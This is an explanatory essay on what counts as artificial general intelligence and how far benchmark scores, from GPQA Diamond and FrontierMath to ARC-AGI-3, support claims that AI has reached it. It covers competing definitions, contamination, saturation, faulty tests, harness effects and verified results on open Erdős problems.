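# How far AI is from general capability: evidence from benchmarks and everyday practical tasks

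## What general capability means and how tests are meant to show it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most tasks, unlike software for a single job such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists a few years later, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023).

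For a long time, the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) stood for a distant goal. In September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition or a test. Meanwhile, robots still fail at much ordinary housework, and software agents leave many practical jobs unfinished. These failures count more heavily against a claim of AGI under some definitions than under others, and the support that high scores give such a claim depends on what the tests can measure.

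### Definitions of AGI

Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Earlier in 2026, Huang told an interviewer that it did, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, R&D World reported in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. The mainstream meaning has narrowed too. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered anything a person could do, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind computing, most of the field turned to tasks that people do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones.

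OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard explained after the Astra launch, this requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. The Charter does not list the jobs or say how to count them, and it leaves open whether physical work counts, though much paid work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but the closure is better evidence of the company's plans than of what the definition means. They also point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that economic value appears only once somebody deploys a system, so a law or custom could keep a fully capable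 system from qualifying.

OpenAI relies on the term less than it did. The principles it published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than its Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Brockman told reporters at the Astra launch that AGI no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now closer to a spiritual concept.

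Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other measures performance against people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, and these tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. Autonomy has a separate six-step scale because people might build an AGI and choose not to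 let it act alone.

The grid also shows how much other definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues put Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at the Competent level and OpenAI's at Virtuoso. A system as good as the median professional would therefore count as AGI under Legg's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging in 2023, and the 2025 update of their paper kept AI at that level, according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*.

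The grid does not include a test. Its designers left open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), found two grades of generality too coarse and proposed five. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a DeepMind team that includes Morris and Legg, divided general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and proposed a protocol for evaluating them. Much of the testing material did not yet exist, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) launched a public hackathon to build it.

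*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of work on which test scores rise and fall together. Ten broad abilities carry ten points each, and each divides into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, splits into deduction, induction, planning, adaptation to feedback, and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe). Examiners give the tasks to a model by hand and may use the best tests available at the time. The definition therefore doesn't depend on any one set of questions, but two examiners may arrive at different scores.

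| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

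GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and nothing for storing new memories, such as an address that a user mentioned earlier in the day. Neither model earned a point for avoiding invented facts. The total adds up scores for unlike abilities, so it does not measure distance travelled towards AGI, although AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an account by people behind the framework, puts GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one choice among many, and that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Their definition requires parity across the whole profile, so GPT-5 does not qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, reaches the same verdict. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on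 19 August 2026, so the 57% describes a 2025 system.

The zero for memory is open to dispute. Engineers work around the gap by giving a model a search tool or letting it keep a very long text in view. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds hide the weakness, and expect the long-text method to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern what a system can do, however it does it. By that rule, a workaround that did the job would count. The disagreement then depends on whether the workaround keeps working, which can be tested with long tasks.

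In a fourth definition, from 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described AGI as flexible, general intelligence with human-like resourcefulness and reliability. His five proposed trial tasks included the physical work of a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus also co-authored the Hendrycks definition, which leaves out motor skills and touch.

| Definition | Standard | Do physical tasks count? | Is autonomy required? |
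|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Unclear | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | At least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | They add generality; not required | No, it has its own scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities | No | No |
| Marcus | Human-like flexibility and reliability, with five trial tasks | Yes, cooking | Not stated |

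A robot's failure to clear a table therefore counts against AGI under Marcus's definition, may count against it under OpenAI's, and is irrelevant under the definitions in the other two rows. Forecasting questions use still other definitions.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, distinguishes the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

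A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks as the model, under stated conditions. The choice of group matters because a model that writes better than a randomly chosen adult may write worse than the median journalist. Bean and colleagues found that only about a third of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with people.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees between steps during a test. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard reported that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which clears the model's internal reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with a harness that lets the model retain it.

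A benchmark is saturated when its best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, leaves almost no room to show whether a successor to Astra is better.

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or their answers. Outsiders often find it hard to confirm. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and had access to the test data while developing its o3 model, so Science News treated o3's success on the test with caution. Access does not prove that the problems entered the training data. As one check, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or asking similar new ones to see whether the score drops.

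Scoring rules differ in how they treat unfinished work. Suppose an agent must find a flight, book it, add a bag and send the itinerary, and it does everything except send the itinerary. Under partial credit, which awards points for each step done, it scores 75%. Under full completion, which requires every step, it scores zero, which is closer to how a customer who needed the itinerary would judge the result.

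Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Researchers look for it in several ways:

- Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. Problems from a mathematics contest that bans calculators lack it as a test of arithmetic, because their writers choose convenient numbers.
- Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance, as when the models that do best on a coding test go on to finish the most real programming jobs.
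- Convergent validity means agreement with other tests of the same ability, as when two separate reasoning tests rank ten models in nearly the same order.
- Discriminant validity means independence from abilities that the test is not about. A reasoning test lacks it if models lose most of their marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong file format.

### From a score to general capability

A score records what one system did with certain items on a certain day. To reach a claim about general capability, a reader must assume that the system would do as well on other items of the same kind, that it would do so outside the test, and that the abilities behind the score extend to most of what people do. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators usually make such assumptions without stating them. The common practice of averaging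 correct answers comes from classical test theory, a model of human testing from the early twentieth century:

observed score = true score + random error

The model assumes that the errors average out to zero and have no connection with ability. A person who misreads one question is unlikely to misread them all, so a longer test gives a better estimate. AI systems break the assumption, because their errors shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms:

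observed score = true score + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Asking more questions reduces only random error. If a test uses one phrasing per question and the same settings for every run, the effects of those choices can remain in the score, and nobody can tell how large they are.

A benchmark score may not show general capability, partly because of how the tasks are chosen. Any benchmark covers only a sample of a much larger set of tasks, often those that were easiest to collect or mark. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra's result was not proof of AGI because the test's environments, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence should be able to do, so Morris and colleagues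 want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Under their scheme, testers can deny a system a given level by identifying tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. A single failure might not be enough, because they expect the required pass rate to be very high but probably below 100%, given that people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. A system that passes most of the benchmark, including new tasks, reaches the level for practical purposes, though it might still fail some untested task.

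Even well-chosen tasks can understate or overstate how a model performs in use if the test conditions differ. A standard harness that wipes a model's reasoning after each move may understate what the same model does in a product that preserves it. More often the test is easier than real work, because it supplies a clear question with a known answer, while people at work must often find out what the problem is, whether it has a solution and when to give up. Science News described a study in which GPT-4 appeared to outperform physicians at diagnosis, and more detailed research in which comparable models did far worse than doctors when the test imitated real conditions. Those models are now old, but newer ones still need to be checked. Cost can also differ between tests and use, since o3 in its expensive mode could use about $3,000 of computing on a single visual puzzle. Users' skill matters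 too. According to Morris and colleagues, DALL-E 2 drew better than most people, but ordinary users got worse images than it could produce because they did not know how to word their requests.

Two systems with the same average score can differ in reliability. If both score 80%, one might always succeed on the same four-fifths of the tasks and fail on the rest, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing any task. An employer could give the first system the work it can do and leave the rest to staff, but would have to check everything the second produced. Distinguishing the two requires repeated trials of the same tasks. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Small failure rates also compound over long jobs. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time and the system cannot repair its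 mistakes, a 20-step job succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). 虎嗅网 cites a measurement in which raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of task that AI could complete alone from 12 hours to 70 minutes.

### Why ease for people is a poor guide

Exams work tolerably well on people because examiners can assume many abilities without testing them. A bar examiner doesn't need to check whether candidates can remember yesterday's conversation, since practically everyone who sits the exam can. Human abilities occur together, so test writers can focus on the ones that differ from person to person. A high mark then supports many conclusions about things the exam didn't test.

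AI systems acquire their abilities differently from people, and abilities that usually occur together in people may not do so in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues found AI systems strongest in areas with vast training data, which have little to do with what people find simple. In early 2025, models that answered doctoral-level science questions could still miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks people find easy, such as perception and movement, are hard for machines and vice versa, describes part of this pattern but does not reliably predict results on individual tasks. For example, people easily answer commonsense questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 also earned full marks on them.

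## Exams and problem sets with known answers

Many scores that people cite as signs of progress towards AGI come from tests with an answer key. Somebody writes a question and records the right answer, and a program checks the model's reply against it. Four well-known examples are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

### How the four tests work

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) introduced 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were working towards doctorates. Other specialists in the same fields scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

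*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced an exam of the same name, with 2,500 questions in many subjects from specialists around the world. Each question has a short or multiple-choice answer that a program can mark and that a quick web search won't find. The organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch. Mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions, according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning. The same paper reports that human experts score above 90%, but gives no source. Nobody is an expert in all of the exam's subjects, so the figure could at most describe specialists answering questions from their own fields.

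FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers, the fourth of which is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model may run Python code before it submits a final answer. Grading depends only on that answer, so a correct guess earns full credit.

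SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 tasks taken from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests that accompanied the original human fix. OpenAI released this set in August 2024, after programmers had screened a larger collection for unclear reports and unfair tests.

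| Test | Score at launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | About 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 24 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 15 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 37.5% without tools (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 10 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |

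Google and Anthropic reported the November 2025 scores for their own models. Stronger models have come out since, so those three figures probably understate what AI can now do. The Tier 4 result comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It also reports that Astra later solved the one problem in the set that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

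### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

These tests are part of a wider pattern. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. For each benchmark they took the scores of the five best models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

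saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart. Suppose the best model scores 93% on a 198-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here about 14, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The standard error is then 10.5 points, and the index is 0.92, which they class as very high. Using all 198 questions would lower the standard error to 2.8 points and the index to 0.32, which is only moderate.

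The count of 29 depends heavily on the number of questions used in the calculation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Five models tied at 20% would produce a high value, a situation Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. "Nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" therefore means that nearly half no longer separate the best models, and some of those may still be far from solved.

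Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those less than two years old, but the difference is small enough to be chance. In a regression that included other features, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Tests with more questions could distinguish between models for longer, as one would expect if statistical noise is part of the problem.

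### Errors in the tests

A test can also stop separating models because its remaining questions are faulty. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems. It allowed for 10% to be cautious, and on that basis estimated that 20% of the benchmark was out of reach for the models of the time. The 42% error rate undermines that estimate, because many of the problems that looked too hard may have been faulty.

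Errors of this kind mostly lower scores. If the answer key is wrong, a model that finds the right answer loses the point, and a model gets it only by giving the same wrong answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two cases from January 2026. In one, a fault in the grader had denied five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 a point they had earned. In the other, a problem was misstated, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch fixed the wording. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the June correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

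The correction also means that the two Tier 4 scores in the table come from different sets of problems, 50 at launch and 43 in September 2026. This accounts for little of the rise. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50. Even if all 19 had been impossible to get right, a launch score of 5% on the whole set would be about 8% on the other 31.

Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lower the scores of models that solve its tasks as described. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Some tests accept only one way of writing the fix, and others check for behaviour that the bug report never mentioned. About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed in this way, so a programmer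 who solved every task as described might score only about 84%, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

The same audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, which raises their scores. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the exact details an unfair test requires, while one that solves the problem afresh fails. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the company Scale AI, are also broken. That figure alone doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, because broken tests could either reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones.

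### Whether high scores are memorisation

Some critics go further and attribute high scores in general to memorisation. Contamination does happen, as SWE-bench Verified shows. FrontierMath allows a partial test of the broader claim because OpenAI has only some of the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 in the tier, and that Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the withheld ones. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 11% of those it had, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Eight solutions are too few to support a much stronger conclusion, and they come from a 2025 model that still failed most of the tier.

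Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones. If leaked answers were the main cause of high scores, private benchmarks should saturate more slowly. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

### Problems with no known answer

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a model is relying on memorised answers, because it can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. But the problems must really be unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas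 Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

Bloom later helped Epoch build a more careful test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures, chosen from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access.

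In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one by finding a counterexample for $218 and the other by a proof for $247. The other four models tested solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five problems. It solved two of these every time it tried and the other three only sometimes, so a single attempt can miss a problem that a model is able to solve. Epoch tried most of the remaining problems two to five times without success.

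The score is low partly because models had to write their proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive from scratch a result that the written proof could cite. A model might find a proof but run out of money before formalising it.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering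 a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The model therefore produced about one group of results for every eleven problems it attempted, but this is only a rough success rate because some of the results are partial solutions.

Checking has gone more slowly. OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others within a day of their release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, read 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos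 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs that no computer has checked.

A Lean proof establishes that an argument is valid, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of ten earlier results from Astra. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations used in particle physics. Five outside physicists checked the Lean code and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.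 Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model had proved a weak form of existence that the official problem statement explicitly excludes. Woit and the five physicists can both be right, because a valid proof may answer an easier question than the official problem.

Originality is also a matter of degree. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of Astra's ten results drew on ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In September, OpenAI published a solution to another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Infobae reported that two mathematicians accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Using a borrowed idea to complete a new proof still takes more than recall, and human mathematicians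 do it all the time. But it doesn't show how far the models can get on problems where the literature has no ideas they can use.

The verified proofs show that AI systems do more than repeat answers they have seen, but some exam scores could still reflect contamination. The October manuscripts came from an unreleased model and concern mathematics, where a computer can check the work, so they provide little evidence about how another model got its scores in biology or on a set of public bug reports.

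### What a saturated exam establishes

If a test is sound and its questions were new to the model, a near-perfect score shows that the model can do the tested task. The result on GPQA Diamond is substantial even allowing for some contamination, because most skilled people failed its questions even with web access. More generally, Akhtar and colleagues write that saturation can mean either that models have mastered a task or only that the test can no longer measure the differences between them.

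A model that does well on one kind of problem may still do poorly on the next harder kind. In 2026, versions of GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős within weeks of each other. Both sets contain research-level mathematics, but the author of a Tier 4 problem already knows the answer, and the model only has to submit that answer. An Erdős problem might have been beyond every known method, and the model had to produce a complete formal proof on a fixed budget. The scores do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap, but they do show that Astra could solve nearly all of Tier 4, which Epoch designed as the hardest part of its exam, while much research mathematics was still beyond it.

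## Unfamiliar puzzles that people solve easily

A high exam score can reflect how much similar material was in a system's training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the same is true of skill at any task, and that tests should instead measure how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for. He designed a set of puzzles to test this, which grew into the three-part ARC-AGI series. For years AI systems could not solve the puzzles, though people could without training.

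### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills across some range of tasks. Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. A developer who supplies enough practice or built-in knowledge can make a program excellent at chess even if it could never learn another game.

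A fair test must therefore control for prior knowledge and practice. The ARC-AGI puzzles do this by requiring only "core knowledge", basic notions that people acquire without schooling, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things pursue goals.

The definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cautions that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure little beyond aptitude for those puzzles.

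### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. One possible rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure. A solver might meet that rule like this:

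1. In the first pair, the "before" grid has a red, a blue and a green shape, and only the blue one remains afterwards. The rule could be "keep blue".
2. In the second pair, a blue shape disappears and a yellow one remains, so colour can't be the rule.
3. In both pairs, the shape that remains covers the most cells.
4. The solver finds the largest shape in the new grid and draws a grid that contains only that shape.

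Each task has a different rule, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per task on the first version of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes per task. The foundation tested its tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task was solvable, which does not mean that each person could solve all of them.

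The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores hardly moved until 2024, although language models became far larger. Scores then rose quickly with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% by July 2026.

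ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for a much shorter time. A leading model scored about 3% in May 2025, Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, and that September OpenAI reported 95.0% from its own testing. Small teams also caught up in the foundation's annual contest, where entries run offline and the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner was Yi-Chia Chen, a researcher with the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

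The foundation attributes much of this rise to real gains in reasoning, but it also believes that developers' training data came to include many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. As evidence that training data included such puzzles, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code.

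A system does not need to be general to score well on the grids. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, only on ARC data. After about four hours on one graphics chip, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are harder. The ARC-AGI-1 result supports the worry that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also fits Chollet's argument, since the model had the kind of practice that a test should control for under his definition.

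### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with 135 simple video games, each designed to differ from existing games and from the others in the set. The foundation made 25 of them public, uses 55 to test commercial models, and keeps 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and rely on different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

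A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't matter. Nothing on the screen explains the controls or the goal.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player doesn't know that. The player might press a key, see which cells change and conclude that they control one of the coloured shapes. A few more moves would show which cells block the way. The end of a level gives the player a clue to what counts as winning, and later levels combine the earlier lessons with new ones. When GPT-6 Astra played tu93 in a set-up that let it write code, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols move, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This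 example comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game once, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

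The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio reduces the reward for trying moves at random until something works. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth. Suppose an AI matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. An AI can earn a little extra by beating the human figure on a level, and this can offset slower levels in the same game.

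| Results published | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

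The March score reflects a rule change. The foundation first compared AI with the second-best of the ten people, and the top score was then 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. In April, it switched to the more lenient median. The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the contest results. It also reports that the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

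### What the adapter changed

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same day. The standard harness clears the model's hidden reasoning after every move, but the model can write notes and read them on later turns. If it works out that a red cell is dangerous but doesn't write this down, it has to work it out again.

The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for long tasks. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation so the model can keep using them.

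The effect was large at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

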